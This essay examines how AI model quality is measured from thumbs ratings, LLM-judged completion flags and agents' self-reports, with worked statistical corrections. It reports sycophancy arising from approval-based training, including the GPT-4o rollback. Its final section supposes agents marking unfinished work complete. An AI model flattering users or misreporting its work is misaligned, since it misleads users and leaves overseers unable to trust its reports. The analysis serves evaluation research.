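Better feedback tools may help people who already want to comment. Sharma and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT with inline comments, help with phrasing and side-by-side comparison, and asked 20 people to use it and ordinary ChatGPT for writing tasks. The share of feedback messages specific enough to act on rose from 66% with the ordinary version to 91% with the new one, and the average message was more than twice as long. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to use each version for at least 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether such tools would get feedback from users who now leave without giving any.

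Weighting adjusts the score using ratings a company already has. Analysts estimate how likely each type of conversation is to be rated, then weight each rating by the inverse of that likelihood. Suppose heavy users have 3,000 conversations, rate 4% of them and approve of 90% of those they rate. Light users have 7,000 conversations, rate 1% and approve of 70% of those they rate. The unweighted approval rate is 157 thumbs-up out of 190 ratings, or 83%. With weighting, each heavy user's rating counts for 25 conversations and each light user's for 100, which lowers the estimate to 76%.

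Weighting works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to rate. Adding more information to the weights doesn't guarantee that. In the data analysis table, weighting by the completion flag raises the estimate from 57% to 59%, but the true figure is 80%. Weights can also become unstable. If only one light user in a thousand rates, a single click stands for 1,000 conversations.

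A sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on a/b, which is unknown. The next table gives the satisfaction rates implied by positive feedback shares of 80% for writing and 60% for data analysis.

| Satisfied users' rating rate compared with dissatisfied users' (a/b) | Writing, share 80% | Data analysis, share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 92% | 82% |
| Half | 89% | 75% |
| Equal | 80% | 60% |
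| Double | 67% | 43% |
| Three times | 57% | 33% |

Writing is ahead in every row because each row assumes the same clicking habits in both kinds of work. If the habits differ, the order can change. For example, if satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to rate in writing but half as likely in data analysis, satisfaction is 67% for writing and 75% for data analysis. The two are level when a/b is about 2.7 times as high in writing as in data analysis, so a reader who finds such a difference implausible can trust the ranking.

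A random survey can help identify which row of the table is right. If 75% of surveyed data analysis users are satisfied but the thumbs-up share is 60%, the odds are 3 in the survey and 1.5 in the ratings, so a/b is about one half. The company could use that ratio to correct the thumbs-up share in later months, provided clicking habits stay the same and the people who ignored the survey resemble those who answered it. It would need a separate survey for each kind of work, since a ratio measured in data analysis may not hold for writing or design.

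## Can users tell good work from work that only pleases them?

Even if every user answered a satisfaction survey, the answers would reflect only the faults users had noticed. The sales manager would have said she was happy with her chart, because she hadn't seen the error in the March figure.

### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such cases. They used language models to annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users are not typical of chatbot users. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's answers between April 2023 and May 2024.

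The annotating models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 12% of these, the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In 79%, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in the remaining 9%, the user reacted to some problems but missed others. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company looking for complaints would catch only 12% of failures. The company should also catch the mixed cases, but including them raises the figure to only 21%.

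The 79% is not the share of failures that users overlooked. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", the user stops writing without having got what they needed, and may know that the answer was bad. Two other common patterns are closer to the sales manager's case. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and neither side mentions it.

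In 63% of the sampled conversations (the same figure by coincidence), the user wrote only one message, so no complaint could follow the answer. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with several messages, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%. The lower figure better describes users who continued the conversation, and it is still high.

### Language models as judges of failure

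All these figures depend on language models' judgement of another model's work. Potts and Sudhof first gave the raw conversations to two annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the two disagreed too often (kappa 0.62). Potts and Sudhof then split the job into two steps. Three models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Each annotator then read only a short report of those tags and labelled whether there was a failure and whether the user reacted. Kappa rose to 0.84, and Opus's labels were used for the full sample.

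The higher kappa is weaker evidence than it looks, because both annotator models read the same report. If the tags are wrong, both will probably reach the same wrong verdict. The models agreed much less on the tags themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether the chatbot made a factual error, 0.55 for whether it missed the user's intent and 0.20 for whether it made an unstated assumption.

These figures also compare models with each other, not with people. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while developing their categories, but they say that thoroughly checking a single conversation by hand can take extensive research. They argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably detect the failures of chatbots from 2023 and 2024 because it is much more capable. That argument is persuasive for a wrong date or broken code, but less so for a silent mismatch, where the annotator has to guess what the user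 wanted, and the user knew but didn't object.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same way by having two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) answer 2,000 single-message requests from WildChat. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, so we can infer little about current assistants from the 63%. But Sonnet gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% for the originals.

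Potts and Sudhof also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. This was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could complain about them. Opus 4.6 was also judging its own answers and those of its peers, so it no longer had the advantage in ability that made it a credible judge of the older chatbots.

### What expertise changes

People who are skilled at using AI complain more. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) applied the same failure labels to about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how fluently each user worked with the chatbot, from minimal to high. The table shows shares of all conversations in each group, calculated by multiplying the paper's published percentages.

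| User's fluency with AI | Any failure | Failure the user reacted to | Failure with no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 24% | 3% | 21% |
| High | 64% | 38% | 14% |

In the rest of the failures, users missed only some of the problems. Failures that drew no reaction at all appeared in a smaller share of conversations for the most fluent users than for the least fluent, although complaints alone would suggest that the most fluent users got by far the worst service. Adding the mixed cases reverses the order, with about 26% for the most fluent users and 21% for the least fluent. The fluent users also brought harder tasks (an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 1.5), which may explain part of their higher failure rate.

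The labels for fluency and visible failure overlap, however. Sonnet judged fluency from the conversation, and pushing back or refining a request counts as fluent behaviour. A user who objects to a bad answer therefore looks more fluent and also makes the failure visible. Because of this overlap, the study can't show that teaching people to use AI would make them notice more errors.

Microsoft compared its inferred satisfaction scores with subject expertise in Bing Copilot data from August and September 2024, using a language model to judge the expertise of both the user and the assistant. Proficient and expert users were satisfied only when the assistant's expertise was similar to theirs, as one would expect if they could recognise a shallow answer. Novices were the least satisfied group whatever the assistant's level.

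This is evidence against the idea that people who know little are easy to please. A novice may receive an expert answer and be unable to use it. Novices also asked about different topics, most often business and finance, followed by education. But nobody graded the answers, so the Microsoft data can't show which group's satisfaction more closely matched the quality of the work.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data analysis task, and graded their work. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company.

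The task made it easy to commit an error that data scientists call label leakage. The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the assistant tended to build the substitute from the same measurements it then used for prediction. For example, if it defines people who work long hours as likely to leave and then predicts leaving from working hours, it will almost always be right. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more doesn't show whether it can predict who actually leaves.

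Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had the flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, although four counted as experts on the study's measure of data science experience. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. Two people asked the assistant to review its own work and ended with complete notebooks that still had the flaw.

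Participants' satisfaction depended more on their attitude to AI than on the result. Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. The answers correlated with participants' later confidence in the output (0.68) and their satisfaction (0.53), but not significantly with the graded completeness or validity of the notebook. One distrustful designer gave the lowest possible confidence score to a notebook that was 63% complete. Only 17 notebooks were graded for validity, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between trust and quality, but it doesn't support using satisfaction as a measure of quality.

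Expertise did help people understand what they had made. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own analysis, and novices scored 22%. The experts' notebooks were somewhat more valid (59% against 50%) but less complete, because several experts spent their time examining the data. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% of participants caught an error that the text of a flawed analysis stated openly. Nobody caught the error in a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the reported correlations were practically zero. Finding it required comparing the text with the numbers.

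The grading also shows that model judges can miss errors. A language model proposed the scores, and two human experts checked them. The experts corrected 15 of 160, mostly where the model had failed to spot label leakage. If the annotators in the WildChat studies overlooked similar errors, there were more unnoticed failures than they counted.

### Perceived and measured benefit

People can miss a subtle error such as label leakage, but they can also misjudge something as simple as how long a task took. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

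Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Ma and colleagues note that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They knew their projects well but still misjudged the tool's effect on their own time.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The estimates therefore leave out some of the work where developers expected AI to help most.

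These results don't show whether developers still overestimate the benefit of AI, because a belief that was wrong in early 2025 may be roughly right now. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR had no measurements to compare with these answers. It looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

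METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for a bias they knew about from METR's 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. That trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both the same developers' beliefs about their speed and their actual speed.

People make similar errors with ordinary tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or editing a sentence. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and on the easier versions it made people 10 seconds slower. The predictions for working without AI were quite accurate, so almost all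 of the error was in the predictions for working with the chatbot.

Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. The AI group ended up more convinced that AI was faster and chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group. A single session can't show the effect of months of use, but it gives no reason to assume that a product's regular users can accurately judge how much time it saves.

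*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, reports that across many studies, findings based on developers' perceptions likewise tended to be more positive than those based on objective measures. The review also warns against equating productivity with tool quality, because assessments of the AI itself were often negative even where reported productivity rose.

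### Approval of answers that serve users badly

Besides missing errors and misjudging benefits, users may approve of an answer because of what makes it bad for them. *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's persecution story, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

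Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more kindly than conversations about code. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

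The ratings follow a different pattern where harm seems to have occurred than where there was only potential for it. The share of positive feedback was again above average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average in those with signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own.

Regret probably explains the difference. Some users came back after sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in a conspiracy were more likely to thank Claude for opening their eyes. But the classifier used such expressions of regret and thanks to decide whether harm had occurred, so the ratings and the labels are not independent.

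Sharma and colleagues also can't tell how the same people would have rated a less accommodating answer. Users who look for validation may simply be generous raters. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to either a more neutral assistant or a sycophantic one, which agrees with or flatters its users at the expense of accuracy.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants consulted a chatbot about conflicts with other people. They rated the sycophantic version's responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The result held for both hypothetical conflicts and live conversations about real ones. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version were also less willing to repair the relationship. A 9% advantage is small compared with the difference between an answer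 that works and one that doesn't, but it could decide a company's comparison of two good versions of an assistant.

Assistants that challenge people may also lose approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant in everyday tasks. Participants rated the "objective" version lower for respect than the ordinary version and both sycophantic ones. They were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinions after talking to it than to the ordinary version, though the overall evidence for an effect on confidence was borderline. If some of those opinions deserved less confidence, the objective version did something useful but still received lower ratings for respect.

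Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what participants thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it swayed them. If a company added such a label and its ratings changed, it could not conclude that the chatbot had less influence on its users.

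### When approval becomes a training target

A company that only reports its thumbs-up share may get too favourable a number, but one that trains on the same ratings also changes the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score each response, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the outcome depends on the weight of each signal.

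Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound, and responses are scored only on correctness and expected approval. A candid response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which response gets the higher total reward depends on the weight given to approval.

| Weight on approval | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
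| 43% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Above a weight of about 43%, training favours flattery, although nobody set out to reward it and correctness still counts for a lot.

The share of approval gains that comes from quality can also shrink as an assistant improves. In a simple model, approval is the sum of quality and flattery, which are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same standard deviation across responses, half of the approval gained by picking the most popular responses comes from better quality. If most responses are already good and the standard deviation of quality is only half that of flattery, quality accounts for one fifth of the gain. Optimizing for thumbs-up ratings could therefore greatly improve a poor assistant but mainly make a good one more flattering.

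OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update trained partly with a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

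OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal along with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the effect came from thumbs. The episode is good evidence that approval can be a harmful training target, but it doesn't isolate the effect of approval as an experiment would.

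OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The company gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures that include thumbs ratings, and those users seemed to like it. A model that has learned to win approval should also get good thumbs ratings. Automated tests looked good too, but none of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

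In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it would not help with a false belief the user never discovers, or with the sales manager's chart if nobody spots the March error.

In the later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even if A/B tests looked good. It still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The evidence on unnoticed failures supports relying on a thumbs-down to find faults much more than on a thumbs-up to rule them out.

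Sharma and colleagues, who drew most of their evidence from Anthropic's data, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback was still central to training. Developers now combine it with other material, such as examples generated from a written description of how the assistant should behave. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. A preference model predicts how good a response is and supplies a reward during training.

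Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and the preference model chose among them. The responses it chose were about as likely to be disempowering as the responses overall. The preference model showed no strong sign of favouring disempowering replies, as the raw thumbs ratings did, but it did little to filter them out. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that graded the responses was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction. Sharma and colleagues want preference models to account for effects on users beyond the moment of rating.

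### Where the user is the right judge

A user knows things that an outside grader can't learn from a transcript, such as what the work is for and how good it has to be. If the sales manager wanted only a rough picture of growth for her own use, an expert who failed the chart for its untidy labels would be applying the wrong standard. Someone who asks for a dinner idea, takes the first suggestion and leaves may also look much like someone who gave up, so some of the users who walked away in the WildChat study may have had what they needed.

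In matters of taste, quality may mostly consist of the user's approval. Potts and Sudhof found silent mismatches especially often in creative writing. But if a user asks for a sad story, gets a wistful one and likes it better, the annotator counts a mismatch that the user doesn't consider a failure.

People sometimes want agreement for its own sake. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users valued ChatGPT's validation and described it as emotional support they could not easily get otherwise. Others found its feedback meaningless once they realised that it would endorse any position. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself and that adults sometimes choose to hand over a decision.

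Users may be able to separate pleasant answers from useful ones if asked about each quality, which a single thumbs-up rating doesn't do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

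Approval can also reflect a real benefit that the researchers' main measure leaves out. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, those with AI saved almost no time but reported less mental effort, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale. This reduction in effort was smaller than people had predicted. Some of METR's developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. They may have overestimated how much AI sped them up, but they were in a good position to know which way of working they preferred.

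Even work that is largely a matter of taste has parts that the user can't judge by looking. A shop owner knows whether she likes a logo, but not whether it will print cleanly or whether it resembles a competitor's trademark. And if the logo is meant to attract customers, she can only guess from her own taste whether they will like it.

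## How is a task marked complete, and how often is the mark right?

Most published completion rates come from a language model that reads the log afterwards, but the user, the assistant or an automatic test can also mark a task complete.

A product can ask the user directly, for example, "Did this solve your problem?" The sales manager knows better than any outside reader what her chart is for, but she would answer yes despite the March error. Many users would skip the question, as they skip thumbs ratings.

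Some assistants mark a task complete themselves by ending the job with a message that the work is done. The assistant can have more information than an outside judge, because it may have opened files and run steps that a transcript omits, but it is grading its own work.

An automatic test avoids both problems if someone can write one. For the sales chart, a program could compare the plotted values with the spreadsheet and fail any chart that turns a blank cell into a zero. But the programmer has to anticipate the error. A test of accuracy alone would have passed the flawed models that professionals built to predict which employees would leave. Tests also work better for calculations and code than for a letter of condolence. Tomlinson and colleagues consider benchmarks, which test AI systems on prepared tasks, more thorough than their own measures of success, but they warn that hand-crafted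 tasks may not represent what people ask for.

### The prompt behind Microsoft's completion rate

Microsoft's prompt for GPT-4o-mini briefly defines three labels. "Not complete" means that the chatbot made no substantive progress, and "partially complete" means that it made progress but did not finish. "Complete" means that it completed the task, which is circular because the prompt never defines what completing a task involves. The prompt also doesn't mention accuracy, and it gives no rule for conversations in which the user stops replying.

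The wording also switches between whether the chatbot "is able to complete" the task and whether it completed it. The two differ when a chatbot explains well how to draw a chart but doesn't draw one.

GPT-4o-mini summarises the task before it rates the result, so the rating depends on the summary. A chart with the wrong measure of growth could pass if the manager's request is summarised as "create a chart of regional sales", but should fail if it is summarised as "compare percentage growth across four regions". Vague requests leave more room for a summary that happens to fit what the chatbot produced.

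Quality appears only in a second question, on whether the chatbot at least halved the time the task would take "with equivalent quality". Tomlinson and colleagues included this question to compare their results with earlier predictions of AI's effects on jobs, but did not use the answers.

They chose a small model because they thought completion was much simpler to judge than work activities. But agreement between people, measured by kappa, was lower for completion than for work activities, which is some reason to doubt this. The two checks did use different conversations and different sets of labels.

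### Checking the flag against two people

Hicke and Tomlinson tested the classifier on 300 WildChat conversations, which they labelled themselves without seeing the classifier's answers. They used a slightly reworded prompt and shortened any message over 5,000 characters to its first and last 2,500. That preserves the gist of a long report but leaves its middle out of the classifier's input.

They drew 100 conversations from each of the model's three labels so that the rarer labels would be well represented, and they could skip any that were not in English. The two annotators gave the same label 62% of the time (kappa 0.25). The model agreed with one annotator 52% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the other 39% of the time (kappa 0.12). The next table, calculated from their published counts, shows how often each annotator considered the task complete.

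| Model's label | First annotator: complete | Second annotator: complete |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partially complete | 53 of 87 (61%) | 74 of 92 (80%) |
| Not complete | 25 of 93 (27%) | 77 of 98 (79%) |

A "complete" label is fairly trustworthy by either annotator's standard, but "partially complete" and "not complete" are much less so. Tomlinson and colleagues count "partially complete" as a failure, yet both annotators thought most of those conversations had succeeded. The second annotator judged nearly the same share of conversations successful whether the model had labeled them "partially complete" or "not complete".

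The two annotators disagreed mostly about conversations without a concrete task, such as those in which the user types only "Hi". The first tended to mark these not complete because the chatbot had accomplished nothing, while the second tended to mark them complete because the chatbot had done everything the user asked. Neither is wrong, since the prompt doesn't determine which label applies.

The model's marks usually matched the first annotator's in such cases, so Hicke and Tomlinson interpret the flag as a sign of how concrete the task was. The rates by type of request fit this interpretation. Among WildChat's light users, the model marked 94% of text-generation requests complete but only 70% of open-ended chats, where the user is exploring or playing without a specific goal.

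Some other questions are easy for both people and models. Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether occupational tasks require touching or moving people or objects, and its kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.84. GPT-5 is a newer model, but the two annotators also agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.80. So the completion flag is unreliable partly because its question is hard to answer, and a better model alone won't fix that.

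### How 81% agreement can mean so little

Hicke and Tomlinson also estimated how often the annotators would agree with the model across all of WildChat, and got 72% and 81%. These are much higher than 52% and 39% because the model marks most conversations complete, the label people agree with most often, and that label counted for only a third of the test sample. The counts in the table would produce both estimates if the model had marked 83% of WildChat conversations complete, 5% partially complete and 12% not complete.

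With those shares, the second annotator would mark about 92% of all conversations complete, and chance agreement would be about 77%. Agreement of 81% is only four points higher, so kappa would be about 0.18. For the first annotator, agreement would be 72%, compared with 61% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.29.

A flag that marked every conversation complete would agree with the second annotator 92% of the time, more often than the model does. It would agree with the first about 70% of the time, almost as often as the model does. But it would be useless for comparing kinds of work, because every kind would score 100%.

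### What errors do to a completion rate

Two numbers describe a flag's errors. Sensitivity is the share of completed tasks that the flag marks complete, and specificity is the share of uncompleted tasks that it marks as not complete. If p is the true completion rate, the positive flags consist of completed tasks that the flag recognises and uncompleted tasks that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

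Suppose the completion flag has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, so it marks 95% of successes and 60% of failures as complete. If the assistant succeeds at 80 of 100 writing tasks, the flag marks 76 of the successes and 12 of the failures as complete, for a measured completion rate of 88%. The table shows three more cases.

| True completion rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
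|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 75.5% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 90.5% |

In the first two rows, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 7. When the flag has the same sensitivity and specificity for two kinds of work, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.35 here. Their order stays correct as long as this number is positive, but the worse kind looks nearly as good as the better one. With this flag, the observed rate can't fall below 60%, even if the assistant never completes a task.

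The last two rows show a more serious problem for comparing kinds of work, because the assistant is equally good at both kinds but the shares flagged complete differ by 15 points. If the judge had lower specificity for data analysis on Bing Copilot because it couldn't open the spreadsheet behind a chart, the real gap between writing and data analysis was wider than the published one.

Sensitivity can differ too. A judge that receives no images may mark good logos as failures. If the true rate for design were 70%, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.70, the observed rate would be 58%.

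The WildChat labels imply values fairly close to these illustrative ones. If we keep the same assumed shares and treat the first annotator's labels as the truth, the model has a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.36. With the second annotator's labels, the figures are 0.85 and 0.47, but this specificity is very uncertain because that annotator judged only 43 conversations less than complete.

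The flag would mark 83% of conversations complete, 13 percentage points more than the first annotator and 9 fewer than the second. Both annotators saw only the transcript. If either had checked the facts or run the code, they would probably have found more failures, and the flag's specificity would be even lower.

### Correcting the rate

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

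true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the values above, an observed rate of 81% gives (0.81 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35, or 60%, the true rate in the second row of the table.

When the flag is weak, the correction is sensitive to small errors because it divides by a small number. With a divisor of 0.35, each point of error in the observed rate becomes almost three points in the corrected rate. If the analyst knows only that specificity is between 0.30 and 0.50, the same observed rate of 81% could mean a true rate anywhere from 44% to 69%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the flag passes successes and failures equally often, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

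The correction sometimes gives an impossible result, such as a true rate of −14% from an observed rate of 55%. Setting that to zero does not fix the cause, which may be an unlucky sample or, more often, sensitivity and specificity values taken from other data. The correction assumes that the flag makes errors at the same rates in the new data as in the data used to check it. Values from WildChat may not hold for Bing Copilot, and values from writing may not hold for design. A company comparing ten kinds of work needs a separate check for each, with enough failures in each to estimate specificity.

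The formula also requires annotators to agree on the correct labels. If another chatbot has an observed completion rate of 75%, the formula gives a true rate of about 40% with the first annotator's values and nearly 70% with the second's. Labelling more conversations would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them. The annotators would first have to agree on how to treat "Hi", perhaps by removing conversations without a task before calculating the rates. Accounting for the remaining uncertainty in a confidence interval is a separate problem.

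### Claude's verdict on Claude

For Anthropic's January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues had the model Sonnet 4.5 judge whether Claude had succeeded in each of a million conversations from the Claude app and a million business requests, all from one week in November 2025.

Appel and colleagues checked their classifiers against a human researcher's ratings, and a simple classifier did better on task success than a more elaborate one. They also dropped the written reasoning step, which helped with only three of their other measures. For the app, the researcher read conversations in which users had given feedback, because giving feedback included permission to read the text. For business requests, they used internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set is fully representative. Users who leave feedback may also say more plainly in the conversation what went wrong, which would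 make those conversations easier to judge than most.

Correcting a measure requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity, ideally for each kind of work, and not only that it is "directionally accurate", as they describe theirs.

Measured success falls as tasks get longer, which is one point in the measure's favor. For business requests, it drops from around 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, success declines so slowly that the line would cross 50% only at about 19 hours. METR, which gives models a fixed set of software tasks, put the equivalent figure for Sonnet 4.5 at 2 hours.

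Appel and colleagues suggest that app users break long jobs into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that people choose tasks they expect to work. Both explanations are plausible, but a lenient judge would have a similar effect. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, an observed success rate of 50% means that only 18% of tasks succeeded, so the true rate would have fallen below 50% at a much shorter task length. Claude also estimated the task lengths, so it could give a request it judged difficult both a long estimate and a failing mark.

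When Appel and colleagues adjusted their productivity forecast for task success, as judged by Claude, the implied gain in US labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year over the next decade. If Claude marks too many failed tasks as successful, even the lower figure is too high, other things being equal.

In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used the same measure to compare new and experienced users. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 points higher. The difference fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points when the analysis also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal life. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but notes that early adopters may be more sophisticated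 and that people who got poor results may have left.

The judge's errors could also explain the difference. Suppose new and experienced users both truly succeed 60% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both groups. If its specificity is 0.60 for new users and 0.50 for experienced ones, their observed success rates are 70% and 74%. Specificity might be lower for experienced users because they write requests so clear and specific that even a failed answer looks like a finished job. Comparing people within the same task doesn't rule this out, because two requests for a company valuation can differ greatly in how precisely they state what the user wants.

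### Agents that say they have finished

Agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can finish a job with far fewer messages from the user than a chatbot needs. In June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. When people used Claude to write a blog post or article, the median conversation in its chat app or Cowork tool had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

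When the user sends only one message, a judge has little evidence beyond the agent's own account. Anthropic added a label for what each conversation produced, such as a report, an explanation or a piece of code, and found some output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The label can show that a report exists, but a report missing two sections gets the same label as a complete one.

People are also less able to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read all their agents' output. Staff instead build tools to monitor the agents. A false report from an agent could therefore go unnoticed, though these findings don't show that agents' reports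 are wrong.

Suppose the sales manager's company gives an agent 1,000 reports to prepare. The agent finishes 700 and marks them all complete. Of the 300 it doesn't finish, it marks 150 complete and 150 incomplete. The completion rate based on the agent's marks is 85%, but the true rate is 70%. In the terms used earlier, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.50.

The company then installs a new version that finishes 750 reports and correctly marks 90% of the rest as failed. Its self-reported completion rate is 77.5%, so it looks 7.5 points worse on the dashboard even though it finishes more work and reports its results more accurately. A team that chose versions by this number would keep the old one, and training the agent to raise the number could reward false claims of completion along with finished work.

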